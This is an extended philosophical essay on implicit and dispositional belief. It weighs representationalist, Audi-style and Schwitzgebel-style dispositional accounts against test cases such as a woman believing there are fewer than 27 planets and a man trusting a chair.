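On this view, Cynthia, who has four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door, has a few core beliefs from which her many other beliefs about the beer follow. If she has stored "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can easily derive that there is beer in the fridge, since she knows that Lucky Lager is beer and that the door is part of the fridge. But she may also have stored "there's beer in the fridge" separately. Or she may have stored neither that nor "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", and be able to derive both from something else.

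"There's beer in the fridge" could not be Cynthia's only record, because it implies nothing about the brand. But she might have one record that there are four bottles of beer in the door and another that the bottles in the door are Lucky Lager. Together, these imply the same things as the single longer record. Nothing Cynthia normally says or does favours one arrangement over the other, and people who attribute beliefs to her do not care which she has.

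Schwitzgebel also doubts that any realistic experiment could tell whether she has a stored record or has to infer the answer. Researchers might time her answers, assuming that she answers faster when she has a record. But answer times also depend on other things, such as how long she takes to understand the words in the question. Researchers might instead look for activity in brain regions associated with explicit inference, but those regions could be active for many reasons when someone wonders whether there is beer in the fridge. He concludes that the distinction between core and implicit beliefs is a "pseudo-distinction" that representationalists need only because of their theory.

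Schwitzgebel (2023) presents this argument in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* alongside two others, one about which representations cause a given action and the other about cases in between believing and not believing. He wrote the chapter for *The Nature of Belief* (Oxford University Press, April 2026), which also includes *Lack of Attitude* (2026), another chapter critical of representationalism.

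His point matters for the theory because the arrangement of Ruth's records affects how far "the key is in the house" is from her core. If she has also stored that the key is in the desk, the distance is two steps instead of four. So if nothing settles what she has stored, what she implicitly believes near the limit is also unsettled. Easy cases, such as whether Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge, are unaffected because the answer is the same on every plausible arrangement.

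### How representationalists can reply

The most direct reply is that a fact can exist even if it is hard to discover. A calculator with a stored table of sums differs from one without, even if no user can tell, and Cynthia might differ from her twin in the same way. This reply answers the objection that the distinction isn't real, but it gives no reason to think that human memory is like the calculator with the table.

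Mandelbaum has offered some reasons of that kind. In *Industrial Grade Realism About Beliefs* (2019), an earlier blog post, Schwitzgebel gave representationalists three options: accept all four commitments, allow that the underlying representations might be quite unlike "there's beer in the fridge", or look for something in between. Mandelbaum replied in the comments that the post described his position fairly, apart from some quibbles about action, and that he was inclined to take the first option. He pointed to a dissertation in which his student Nic Porot argued for a language of thought in a wide range of animals, including insects, and to statistical models of thinking that use a probabilistic version of it. He granted that deep learning seems at odds with a language of thought, but he did not think it was a model of the human mind, a view he called "just a statement of faith". If his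 evidence is good, it supports the claim that minds use sentence-like representations, but it leaves open which ones Cynthia has.

A better answer to that question may be that she has several. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2025), which Mandelbaum wrote with a co-author, still explains implicit beliefs as contents that a person can easily derive from what she already believes, such as that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. But it also describes models on which memory consists of separate fragments, with redundant copies of the same belief in different fragments. Cynthia might have a record about beer in a fragment about shopping, and another about Lucky Lager in a fragment about her school friends. Dozens of overlapping records about beer are much more plausible than ten million, and a representationalist who accepts them doesn't have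 to pick one as the real core belief.

Fragments may also help with conflicting beliefs. If the man with two conflicting records of his sister's birthday combined them, he could derive anything, including that Paris is in Peru. If they are in separate fragments, he normally doesn't combine them, and the theory need not imply that he believes such things. But then some easy consequences no longer count as beliefs. Suppose a man knows that the museum is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, but sets off for the museum anyway. If the two facts are in different fragments, he did not implicitly believe that the museum was closed. That is arguably the right result, though it means that ease of derivation depends on how memory is divided as well as on logic.

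Others have given up the idea that having a belief means having a record of it. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, identifies having a belief with being disposed to use an appropriate representation. On such a view, Cynthia can believe there is beer in the fridge as long as she would use a suitable representation when it mattered, whether she retrieved it or made it on the spot. This avoids the question of what she has stored, but it is also much closer to the dispositional views.

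In the comments on the 2019 post, the philosopher Devin Curry proposed separating two things that people call beliefs. One is the everyday notion, which picks out patterns in what people do and say, and the other is whatever discrete stored states psychologists may discover. Mandelbaum called this "totally reasonable" and said that he did not care to define belief. He wanted to know whether cognitive science contains a state close enough to the everyday notion to explain why that notion works so well. If that is his question, he and Schwitzgebel disagree less than it seemed. But then a theory of stored beliefs does not by itself explain what makes it true, in the everyday sense, that the woman believes there are fewer than 27 planets.

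### The four test cases

On this view, even before anyone asked, the woman believed that there are fewer than 27 planets, because the derivation from her record that there are eight is very short. This assumes that she can compare two numbers in a single operation. The derivation would be long if she had to count up from 8 to 27.

Someone who has to work out 17 × 24 did not already believe that it equals 408. Even if she has memorized the multiplication table, she has to go through several steps and keep the interim results in mind. Someone who found the answer obvious would have believed it already, and people in between are borderline cases.

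Since the person has stored no premise about the red books, the view also implies, clearly and plausibly, that she does not believe there are more than three until she looks.

The chair is the hardest case. If the man with the letter has stored that chairs hold people, and has noticed that this is a chair, he can infer in one step that it will hold him, so he implicitly believes it. If he has only a habit of sitting on chairs, he has no premise to infer this from, and the view implies that he does not believe it, even though he is putting his whole weight on the chair. A representationalist could make an exception and say that he believes it because he acts as if it were true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia warns, a representationalist who attributes belief wherever behaviour fits the pattern, whatever the person has stored, is close to giving up representationalism.

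## The view that there is only a disposition to form the belief

On the core-belief view, people already believe whatever follows easily enough from what they have stored. Robert Audi thinks such accounts attribute too many beliefs. He set out an alternative in "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), which he later included in his collection *Rational belief* (2015). On this alternative, a woman who has never wondered whether there are fewer than 27 planets most likely has no belief about it, only a disposition to form one.

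### Having a belief and being ready to form one

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection *Rational Belief*, Audi's distinction between beliefs and dispositions to believe is more important than his distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. Someone at a desk dispositionally believes that her computer has a qwerty keyboard even while she isn't thinking about it. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form, under suitable conditions, a belief that one does not yet have. Audi explains the difference partly by how a person gets to the proposition. She can retrieve a proposition from memory if she dispositionally believes it, but if she is merely disposed to believe it, she can reach it "only through a belief formation process".

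A person could presumably form infinitely many beliefs about how numbers are related. She would form each one if she thought about the numbers in question, but it isn't realistic to say that she already has them all dispositionally.

Audi describes dispositions by their "realization conditions", the circumstances that trigger them, and their "constitutive manifestations", the kinds of event in which they show. *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition* (Byerly 2012) illustrates these terms with a fragile glass. The realization conditions of its fragility involve a certain amount of pressure, and the constitutive manifestation is shattering. A property that had nothing to do with shattering or breaking would not be fragility. Someone who dispositionally believes p might show it by saying that p or by relying on p in her plans, whereas someone who is disposed to believe p shows it by coming to believe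 p. Because their manifestations differ, these are different dispositions, even if the same question triggers both.

Suppose two steel needles lie in a drawer, and only one is magnetic. The magnetic needle has the power to pick up iron filings even when there are none nearby. The other needle lacks this power but would acquire it if someone stroked it with a magnet. A person with a dispositional belief is like the magnetic needle, and a person with a disposition to believe is like the other one. If someone tests the needles by holding a magnet to them, both will stick to it, and both may end up magnetic. Asking the woman about 27 planets is a test of this kind, because the question can produce the belief it was meant to detect.

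A disposition to believe has grounds, which may be other beliefs or experiences of perception, introspection or memory. In the planets case, the ground is the stored belief that there are eight planets. A man reading in his kitchen may hear the refrigerator humming without attending to it, and come to believe that it is humming only when his wife mentions it. Someone who can picture her grandmother's kitchen may realise only when a cousin asks that the window was to the left of the stove.

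These grounds help Audi avoid the conclusion that people are disposed to believe almost anything they understand, simply because they could come to believe it given the right evidence. He argues that someone who is disposed to believe p already has a causal basis for believing it, and only needs to think of p to believe it. The woman in the planets case could come to believe that her neighbour had bought a horse, but merely thinking of it would not be enough. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this distinction valuable but thinks it needs more work.

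Byerly's notion of a disposition to believe is broader than Audi's. He says he is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat when he has the visual experience of one, and to believe that something is morally wrong when a situation horrifies him. He has the first disposition even when no cat is around, and nobody would say that he then believes he is seeing one. Audi's dispositions are easier to mistake for beliefs because the person already has grounds for the belief.

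Aristotle drew a similar distinction in *De Anima* II.5. He says that a person may be a "knower" because humans are able to learn, because he has learned grammar and can use it whenever he likes, or because he is using it now to recognise a letter as an A. The person who has learned grammar but is not using it resembles someone with a dispositional belief. The woman in the planets case falls somewhere between him and the person who has yet to learn, since she needs no teaching to reach the answer. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke attacked the doctrine that some truths are innate in everyone, including children who have never thought of them. He argued that if this meant only that children have the capacity to know those truths, then every truth anyone comes to know would be innate. The same point applies to belief, but it counts only against those who treat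 a bare capacity as a belief, and the woman has more than a bare capacity.

### The argument from economy

The reviewer calls Audi's account economical, because it reduces the number of beliefs that we would otherwise be tempted to attribute. For the planets case, the argument could go as follows:

1. Forming the belief when she hears the question is enough to explain why the woman says yes at once.
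2. Nothing else about her requires that she believed it earlier.
3. We should not attribute a belief to someone unless something requires it.
4. Therefore, we should not say that she believed it before she heard the question.

Forming the belief on the spot is plausibly enough to explain her answer. She knows that there are eight planets, comparing 8 with 27 takes no effort, and the red books case shows that people can form a new belief and report it almost immediately. Functionalism also offers some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects, often hold that reflecting on propositions from which p straightforwardly follows typically causes the belief that p. If reflecting on the number of planets causes the woman to believe that there are fewer than 27, then presumably she didn't believe it before.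 Someone who thinks that she did could reply that reflection only makes the belief occurrent. That may be so, but it doesn't show that an earlier belief is needed to explain her answer.

Whether anything else requires an earlier belief depends on the case. The woman would be surprised to hear that there were 30 planets, and in the toy shop she would assume that some of the 27 models were moons. Her belief that there are eight planets explains both reactions. The man with the letter is a harder case, since he sits down without being asked whether the chair will hold him, so a belief formed in reply to a question can't explain his sitting. Dispositionalists would reject the premise, because they hold that someone with the right dispositions to act, think and feel already has the belief.

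The appeal to economy is the most doubtful part of the argument. Economy sometimes favours attributing a belief even while it has no effect, so the better explanation isn't always the one with fewer beliefs at any given time. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who puts a phone in her pocket and takes it out an hour later. She believed it was there at both times. It is simpler to suppose that she kept the belief for the whole hour than that she lost it and formed it again. This reasoning doesn't support attributing a belief to the woman in the planets case, because she had no earlier belief to keep.

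It is also unclear whether Audi's account is any simpler. Core-belief theorists agree that the woman has no separate record in memory that there are fewer than 27 planets. When they say she believes this, they are describing a consequence of what she has stored, so denying that she believes it would not reduce the number of records in their picture of her mind. Similarly, a man with a ten-pound note in his wallet also has more than five pounds and more than six, and denying this would not make his finances simpler. Simplicity supports Audi only if every belief is a separate state with its own causes and effects. Representationalists accept this about core beliefs, but the two sides disagree about whether it is true of implicit ones.

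If pushed further, the argument would also eliminate dispositional beliefs. Kai, who read that snails are hermaphrodites, did not think about it for several days and then told his daughter. One could say that he formed the belief afresh during the video, from whatever traces his reading had left, and need not have believed it in between. The philosopher Palermos discusses a position of this kind, "epistemic presentism", on which there are no dispositional beliefs and people can believe, and therefore know, things only in the present. One motive for it is the worry that a common-sense functionalist account of belief gives people far too much knowledge. On this position, a woman thinking about her lunch does not believe that there are eight planets, let alone that there are fewer than 27. Audi can resist it only if retrieving a belief differs from forming one.

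### Retrieving and forming

Retrieving a belief and forming one both use memory. To work out that there are fewer than 27 planets, the woman has to recall that there are eight. In retrieval, she would recall the very proposition she believed before, rather than work it out from something else she remembers.

Audi's view makes belief depend heavily on exactly what a person has stored. Cynthia may have a record that there is beer in the fridge, or only a record that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. On the core-belief view, she believes that there is beer in the fridge either way, but Audi holds that she believes it only if she has already formed and kept that belief. Otherwise she is merely disposed to believe it. So if Schwitzgebel is right that there is no fact about which records she has, then on Audi's view there may be no fact about whether Cynthia, who bought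 the beer, believes that there is beer in her fridge.

A further difficulty comes from memory research, which Frise takes to show that people typically do not keep copies of what they once thought. Memory tends to keep the gist, and the rest forms only when a person recalls it, partly in response to the cue. Her confidence at that moment then determines whether she endorses what comes to mind. Frise concludes that if believing p requires a representation with the content p, people don't have stored beliefs. He grants that memory may keep some representations unchanged, such as those of well-memorised facts, but he thinks it would be odder for people to have stored beliefs in only those facts than to have none.

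Frise considers the reply that a person represents p as long as her memory gives her the potential to represent it. He rejects this because memory also gives people the potential to represent many things they have never thought of, and it would be absurd to say they already believe them. At most, he says, they are disposed to believe them. Frise therefore agrees with Audi about propositions that nobody has considered. But his argument makes Kai's belief about snails look much like the woman's readiness to judge that there are fewer than 27 planets, since in both cases the person produces the content when prompted. Frise is neutral, however, about whether belief requires representation, and he thinks that people do have stored beliefs if beliefs are sets of dispositions.

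In some cases, a person partly recalls an answer and partly works it out again. Suppose a man worked out 17 × 24 last week. Today he remembers only that the answer was a little over 400 and ended in 8, and from this he gets 408.

Audi could allow for such cases and still defend the distinction by asking what would happen if the person lost her grounds. Frise discusses an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a man called Ichabod formed a belief years ago on excellent evidence. Ichabod has since forgotten all the evidence, but he still affirms the proposition without hesitation whenever he thinks of it. A disposition to believe could not outlast its grounds in this way, because it depends on the person still having them. If the woman forgot how many planets there are, and had no vague memory that it was about ten, she would no longer be ready to say that there are fewer than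 27. But if she had once considered the question and remembered her answer, she might still be sure of it.

This test requires only that what a person keeps of one belief can survive the loss of others, not that memory holds exact copies. It might even apply to Cynthia, if we could find out whether she would still think there was beer in the fridge after forgetting about the Lucky Lager. In practice, finding this out would be hard, because the gist of a memory often survives when the details have gone.

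The test also shows that the distinction can matter little in daily life. Suppose someone asks the woman the question about planets on Monday and she remembers her answer. On Audi's view, she believes on Tuesday that there are fewer than 27 planets, but she did not believe it on Sunday. Only on Tuesday could she forget that there are eight planets and still believe that there are fewer than 27. But as long as she remembers that there are eight, she will say and do much the same things on both days, and her friends would describe her beliefs in the same way.

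### "I knew that already"

If Audi is right, the woman may well not believe that there are fewer than 27 planets until a planetarium guide tells her so. But she would probably tell the guide that she knew that already, and it would be strange for him to reply that she had not believed it until he spoke.

Audi could reply in several ways. People often say "I knew that" to mean only that something is not news to them, and it is not news to the woman because it follows so obviously from what she knew. She is also judging now what she believed then. Since the new belief fits everything she thought before, she doesn't notice any change of mind and could easily conclude that she had believed it all along. Finally, "she didn't believe it" usually suggests that she thought it was false, just as "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that the speaker thinks it will stay dry. The guide would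 sound less strange, though still somewhat strange, if he said that she had not yet formed a belief about it.

These replies weaken the objection, but they don't explain why people talk differently about the red books. Nobody who hadn't yet looked at the shelf would say "I knew that already" on hearing that it held more than three. Audi can point out that the woman in the planets case had her grounds before the question came up, while the person at the shelf did not. But if people say that they "already believed" something whenever they already had such obvious grounds for it, then perhaps this is one of the things "believe" means. Audi's distinction would still be useful to psychologists and philosophers, but it would not show that the everyday statement about the woman is false.

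The view also denies people a vast number of beliefs that we readily attribute to them, but only those that nothing has yet led them to form. It can allow that people believe they have heads, which is one of the mundane beliefs listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many people have probably never asked themselves whether they have a head, but a theory on which they did not believe it would be hard to accept. On Audi's distinction, a person can form a belief without consciously considering it, and most people presumably formed this one as small children.

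Some of the beliefs that Audi's view rules out are hard to give up. The encyclopedia's example of a belief with very little practical relevance is an American homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice. If he has never thought about churches in Nice, then on Audi's view he probably does not believe this. Yet he knows that French cities have churches and would say yes without hesitation if asked, so he is not ignorant or undecided in any ordinary sense. It seems more natural to say that he believes it than that he has no belief about it. The reviewer counts the reduction in beliefs as a merit of Audi's account, which is reasonable for the endless series of beliefs about 28, 29, 30 and more planets, since few people would mind giving those up.

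### How the view classifies the four cases

If the woman has never considered whether there are fewer than 27 planets, she has only a disposition to believe that there are, grounded in her belief that there are eight. She forms the belief when the question comes up, or perhaps earlier, if something like the box in the toy shop prompted it.

Someone who has to work out 17 × 24 is not even disposed, in Audi's sense, to believe that it equals 408, because she would have to do the calculation and not just think of the proposition. The view therefore can explain why her case seems different from that of the woman in the planets case, even though it implies that neither already has the relevant belief. Someone good enough at mental arithmetic to see that the proposition is true as soon as she thinks of it does have the disposition.

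The man with the letter is the hardest case for this view, as he was for the core-belief view. Audi allows that a person can form a belief he was disposed to form without thinking of the proposition. Perhaps seeing the chair was enough to make the man believe, as he began to sit down, that it would hold him. That belief would explain why he sat down, but there is little independent evidence that he formed it. If he didn't, defenders of the view have to explain his sitting by something else, such as a general belief about chairs or a habit.

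The red books case suits the view best. The person facing the shelf had no belief about how many red books there were until she looked, however quickly she then agreed that there were more than three. If the red covers were already part of her visual experience, she had a perceptual ground for the belief and was disposed to form it. If she had to turn her eyes to the covers first, she had only the capacity to find out.

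## The view that having the right dispositions is believing

Audi contrasts believing something with merely being disposed to come to believe it. Dispositionalists think that believing consists in having dispositions, so they reject the choice between a state the woman in the planets case was already in and a readiness to respond. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, the woman may already be disposed to be surprised if she hears that there are 30 planets. If so, a statement about how she would respond also describes her present state.

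This alone does not show that she believes there are fewer than 27. The disposition to form a belief that Audi describes is also a property she has now, just as an unmagnetised needle already has the capacity to become a magnet. Dispositionalists still have to say which dispositions make up a belief and which only lead to one.

### Whether a disposition is a state

Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) helped popularize dispositional accounts of the mind, would not have called a disposition a state. He held that calling a glass brittle only entitles others to infer that it will break if hit. David Armstrong objected that something in the glass must make this true, and identified its brittleness with the molecular structure that causes it to break. Philosophers call such a structure the "categorical basis" of the disposition. On Ryle's account, attributing a disposition to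 the woman only tells people what to expect of her, while on Armstrong's it reports a present state of her brain, even if the speaker knows nothing about brains.

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, leaves the question mostly open, but he doubts that the basis matters when people attribute attitudes. He imagines visitors from a distant star who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, feel pleased when they do, and picture the praise they will get at home. People would naturally say that the visitors value molybdenum more than gold, before knowing anything about their biology. Schwitzgebel thinks this would be right even if the visitors turned out to be balsa wood all the way through, if that were possible. The example suggests that everyday attributions don't depend on any particular basis, but it gives no reason to think that anything could have such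 complicated dispositions without some internal structure to explain them.

If believing is a disposition, people also lose some of their authority about what they believe. As *The Dispositional Analysis* points out, a person can't discover her own dispositions just by looking inward, any more than she can tell that a rubber band is elastic just by inspecting it. Claims about either are generalisations about what would happen, and they need the same kind of evidence. So when the woman tells the planetarium guide that she already knew there were fewer than 27 planets, she gives him some evidence that she believed it, but how she would have acted and felt beforehand also matters.

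### From actions to feelings and inferences

The simplest version of the view is that to believe p is to be disposed to act as if p were true. Price objected in his Gifford lectures that a man may firmly believe that toadstools are poisonous and still eat one for breakfast, because he takes it for a mushroom. To allow for this, the view would have to say that he acts as if p were true when he believes that p is relevant, which uses belief to explain belief. Drawing on remarks by F. P. Ramsey, Price revised the view to treat a belief as one of the premises a person is disposed to use in deciding what to do. But some beliefs never affect what a person does. Price believed that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent, for example, but he had never had occasion to act on it.

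His next lecture, *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, therefore adds other signs of belief. A passenger who leaves the map folded for twenty minutes shows by doing nothing that he thinks the car is on the right road. Hopes and fears also depend on beliefs, and Price thought that surprise was perhaps the feeling most closely connected with belief. Returning to *The Dispositional Analysis* in a third lecture, he added inference. If a man says that a college quadrangle is square but is not surprised to find one side three yards longer than another, we begin to doubt that he believes it. Price concluded that belief is a "multiform disposition". *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* quotes a similar, earlier description by Ryle, who says that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin is prone to skate warily, to shudder and to imagine disasters, as well as to say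 that it is thin. Philosophers call such a disposition "many-track", unlike solubility, which shows itself only in dissolving.

Price thought that a belief normally spreads to its obvious consequences, often without any conscious reasoning. If he believed that a colleague had left for New York two days earlier, he would be surprised to meet the colleague in Oxford that evening, though he had never inferred that the colleague was unlikely to be back. When the consequence is obvious and certain, the whole disposition carries over at full strength, so someone who is sure that there are eight planets is equally sure that there are fewer than 27. But Price says that when a person reasons consciously to a conclusion, her assent begins a new disposition, which fits the case of someone who has to work out 17 × 24. The New York example is hard to reconcile with the requirement, which Price included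 in the acting-as-if analysis, that a person must at some time have entertained whatever she believes.

Ruth Barcan Marcus and Robert Stalnaker kept the connection with action but did not treat belief as a relation to a sentence. For Marcus, a believer is disposed to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained, given her needs and desires, so animals without language can have beliefs. For Stalnaker, a person believes p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, in a world where p and her other beliefs were true. He identified the content of a belief with the set of possible situations in which it is true. Every situation with exactly eight planets is one with fewer than 27, so on his view anyone who believes that there are exactly eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 27.

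This is a simple account of the planets case, but it implies that people have too many other beliefs. Since 17 × 24 = 408 is true in every possible situation, everyone would believe it. Stalnaker answered that people who seem ignorant of mathematics are ignorant of what certain sentences express, and that a person can have information in separate fragments that she hasn't put together. The first answer is unconvincing for someone who fully understands "17 × 24 = 408" but hasn't done the multiplication.

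Dennett decides what a system believes by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the system as rational and working out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been in a position to learn. Someone taking this stance then works out what the system ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. The method easily yields beliefs that nobody has considered. In an example that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, Dennett guesses that it had never occurred to his audience that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though hearing this would hardly tell them anything new. But a perfectly rational agent would also know at once that 17 × 24 is 408, so predicting a real person requires allowing for that person's limits. Schwitzgebel describes his own view as what might result from combining Ryle and Dennett and giving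 inner experience the same importance as outward behaviour.

### Schwitzgebel's stereotypes

Schwitzgebel explains belief by means of stereotypes. A stereotype of a thing is the cluster of properties that people associate with it, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers. The stereotype for a belief is a cluster of dispositions, and having the belief is matching the stereotype well enough, in the respects that matter in the context. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* sorts these dispositions into three kinds. Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge is disposed:

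- to say so, and to go to the fridge when she wants a beer (behavioural dispositions);
- to feel surprised if she opens the fridge and finds none (phenomenal dispositions, which concern conscious experience);
- to conclude that there is beer in the house (cognitive dispositions, which include drawing inferences).

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Even sincere agreement is not enough, since people sometimes agree with sentences they don't really understand. A belief can also have a stereotype that no one has thought of before. Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that Ed's bowling ball is full of custard. We can easily say how someone who believed that would behave if Ed were about to bowl.

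The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe may know that he has beer but be too stingy to offer any to a thirsty guest. This doesn't count against his believing that he has beer, because he holds back only in certain situations and still goes to the fridge when he is alone. If he denied having beer without such a reason, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate excused departures from the rest, but he points out that people manage without one for most generalisations, such as that traffic in Los Angeles slows down at five.

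A person can match a stereotype to a greater or lesser degree, so there are in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that she believes something or that she doesn't. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But when she talks about a male anarchist, she correctly treats *anarquista* as masculine, and if the word came to mind she would take back the generalisation. She is quite confident of the generalisation in some situations and would confidently deny it in others, which is different from being 60% sure of it. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described what she would say, do and feel in each situation, there is no further question about what she really believes.

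In *Against dispositionalism*, the representationalists Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reply that such cases seem to lack answers only because the descriptions leave out what the person has stored and which of her mental processes can use it. Moore and Botterill add that the cases differ in kind. A man who can pick out an old friend's name from a list, but can't recall it unaided, has a stored belief that he has trouble retrieving. Someone who feels sure in church that there is a higher power, but doubts it in a seminar, has conflicting beliefs. A description of what these people would do could leave out this difference.

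This seems right about explanation. But Moore and Botterill also accept that it can be vague what a person really believes, and that representationalism needs no rule for how widely available a representation must be before the person believes its content. Dispositionalists and representationalists can therefore both say that Ellen partly believes the generalisation, so in-between cases support dispositionalism less than Schwitzgebel supposes.

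### Believing and being ready to believe

The hardest question for dispositionalists is how believing p differs from being ready to believe it, since both are dispositions that lead a person to say yes when asked whether p. Their best answer is that a believer is disposed to do much more than say yes. Even before anyone asks her, she is disposed to be surprised if p proves false, to rely on p in her plans, and to draw conclusions from it. Someone who is only ready to believe p will acquire most of these dispositions when the question comes up.

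One way to apply this is to ask how much being asked the question changes the person. Suppose an invoice for 17 boxes of 24 tiles lists 418 tiles. Someone who has never worked out 17 × 24 would probably miss the mistake, but she would notice it if she had just done the sum. Doing the sum changes what she would do even when nobody asks her about it. The person facing the shelf also changes. Before she looks, she would not be surprised to learn that it holds only two red books, and afterwards she would be. The question about 27 planets changes the woman much less. The day before she heard the question, she would already have thought a chart showing 30 planets was wrong.

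As with the toy shop, her belief that there are eight planets already explains her reaction to the chart. Schwitzgebel can accept this, because on his view stereotypes overlap. A person who believes there are eight planets is disposed to look for the missing one on a chart that shows seven, and this is equally typical of someone who believes the number of planets is one less than nine. So by matching one stereotype she nearly matches many others, and she needs no further change to have the related beliefs. This also explains how one fact learned at school can give her endlessly many beliefs without filling her memory.

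The match gets worse as the wording moves away from what she would naturally say. Schwitzgebel holds that attributions shade smoothly from apt to awkward to silly, and he thinks this counts against a sharp line between core beliefs and the rest (part of his Problem of Tacit Belief). One of his examples is the belief that Shakespeare probably underestimated the number of planets. A woman who knows roughly when Shakespeare lived, and that astronomers found some of the planets later, might agree after a moment's thought. But she has few of the other dispositions, so the best answer is that she already partly believed it.

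The four test cases come out as follows:

| | Agrees when asked | Would be surprised by evidence against it | Relies on it before the question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fewer than 27 planets | At once | Yes | Seldom, if ever | Believes it, or very nearly |
| (b) 17 × 24 = 408 | After a calculation | Only if the suggested answer is far off | No | Mostly does not believe it |
| (c) This chair will hold me | At once | Yes | Yes | Believes it |
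| (d) More than three red books | After looking | No | No | Does not believe it |

In case (b), the person would be startled to hear that the answer was 40,000, and she might see at once that the answer can't be odd. These reactions are as typical of someone who believes the answer is 418 as of someone who believes it is 408. Her existing belief is better described as something vaguer, such as that the answer is a few hundred. There are borderline cases between (a) and (b) here too.

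The chair case was difficult for both the core-belief view and Audi's, but on the dispositional view it is the clearest case of belief. The man with the letter puts his whole weight on the chair, makes no plans for a fall, and would be astonished if it collapsed. It doesn't matter whether he has stored a premise about chairs or has only a habit. But he could also be a partial case. Suppose that when someone asks whether the chair will hold him, he looks down, sees that it is rather old, and says he isn't sure. If he would have answered this way all along, his actions fit the belief but his answer does not. Dispositionalists can describe this mixture without having to decide whether he believes the chair will hold him.

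### Whether dispositions cause anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that dispositionalists can't explain how beliefs cause behaviour. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to act likewise produces an action only together with some mental event, such as the activation of a representation. Dispositionalists might say that the real cause is the disposition's categorical basis, which must be either neural or psychological. If it is neural, it probably varies too much between people to explain why those who share a belief behave in similar, predictable ways. If it is psychological, it most likely consists of mental representations, and dispositionalism is then no longer distinct from representationalism. Dispositionalists could instead deny that beliefs cause anything. But Schwitzgebel accepts that people draw inferences from their beliefs, and an inference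 is a process in which some beliefs cause another.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support the argument with experiments. In a study from the 1950s, people sorted cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pile up the spades and clubs than when told to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. The two instructions pick out the same cards, so a disposition to pile up those cards can't explain the difference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain it by the form of the representations, since the one for the second instruction includes negations that people have to translate. In another study, people did a boring task and were then paid either one dollar or twenty to tell others that it was fun. Those paid one dollar later said they had liked the task more than those paid twenty did. On the standard explanation, the people paid one dollar had no good excuse for lying, and they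 eased their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

Schwitzgebel's earlier work suggests a reply. He set out to say when it is right to attribute a belief, not to describe the mechanism that produces behaviour, and he allows that representational theories may work better for other purposes. He was also willing to identify believing with a categorical state, provided this state always goes together with the right dispositions under our laws of nature. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think no neural state could meet that condition. But a dispositionalist need not find a single basis for the dispositions. Porcelain and glass are both fragile, for somewhat different reasons, yet "it broke because it was fragile" is true of both and gives people a reason to pack them carefully. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum grant that personality traits, such as conscientiousness, help to explain and predict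 behaviour in this way, though they deny that such explanations identify a mechanism.

They would answer that if representations are what explain behavior, then beliefs are representations, because we should rely on the best science of a thing to say what it is. This argument is strong when there is a representation with the right content, such as when someone has just heard an instruction about cards. It is much weaker for implicit beliefs, which have no records of their own. It may show that an implicit belief isn't a separate cause of what the woman does, but not that she lacks the belief.

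### Beliefs that incline people to nothing in particular

Moore and Botterill build on an older objection that what a person does because of a belief depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it, but Socrates did. They argue that examples such as beer in the fridge make the dispositional view look better than it is, because shared customs and desires produce a typical response in those cases. The effects of other beliefs vary with the person and the situation. One person who believes it is 6.30 a.m. goes back to bed, while another runs for a train. Still other beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have little connection with most people's desires. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs are stored information, which does not incline people to do or feel anything in particular until it combines with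 other states of mind. On this view, dispositions are evidence of a belief because they are partly its effects.

Schwitzgebel answers that the original objection was aimed at philosophers who wanted to replace talk of the mind with talk of behaviour. He has no such aim, so he can mention a person's other beliefs and desires when he describes her dispositions. Someone who believes it is 6.30 is disposed to get up if she wants to catch the seven o'clock train, and to stay in bed if she has nothing to do before nine. Moore and Botterill reply that any list of such dispositions would be hideously complicated. They are right about that, but Stalnaker's formula makes a list unnecessary because it applies to any desires a person might have. Someone who grasps the formula can work out what to expect of a person in a new situation, much as people seem to do in ordinary life. However, she has to start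 from what the world would be like if p were true, which gives some support to Moore and Botterill's claim that the content of a belief comes first and the typical behaviour follows from it.

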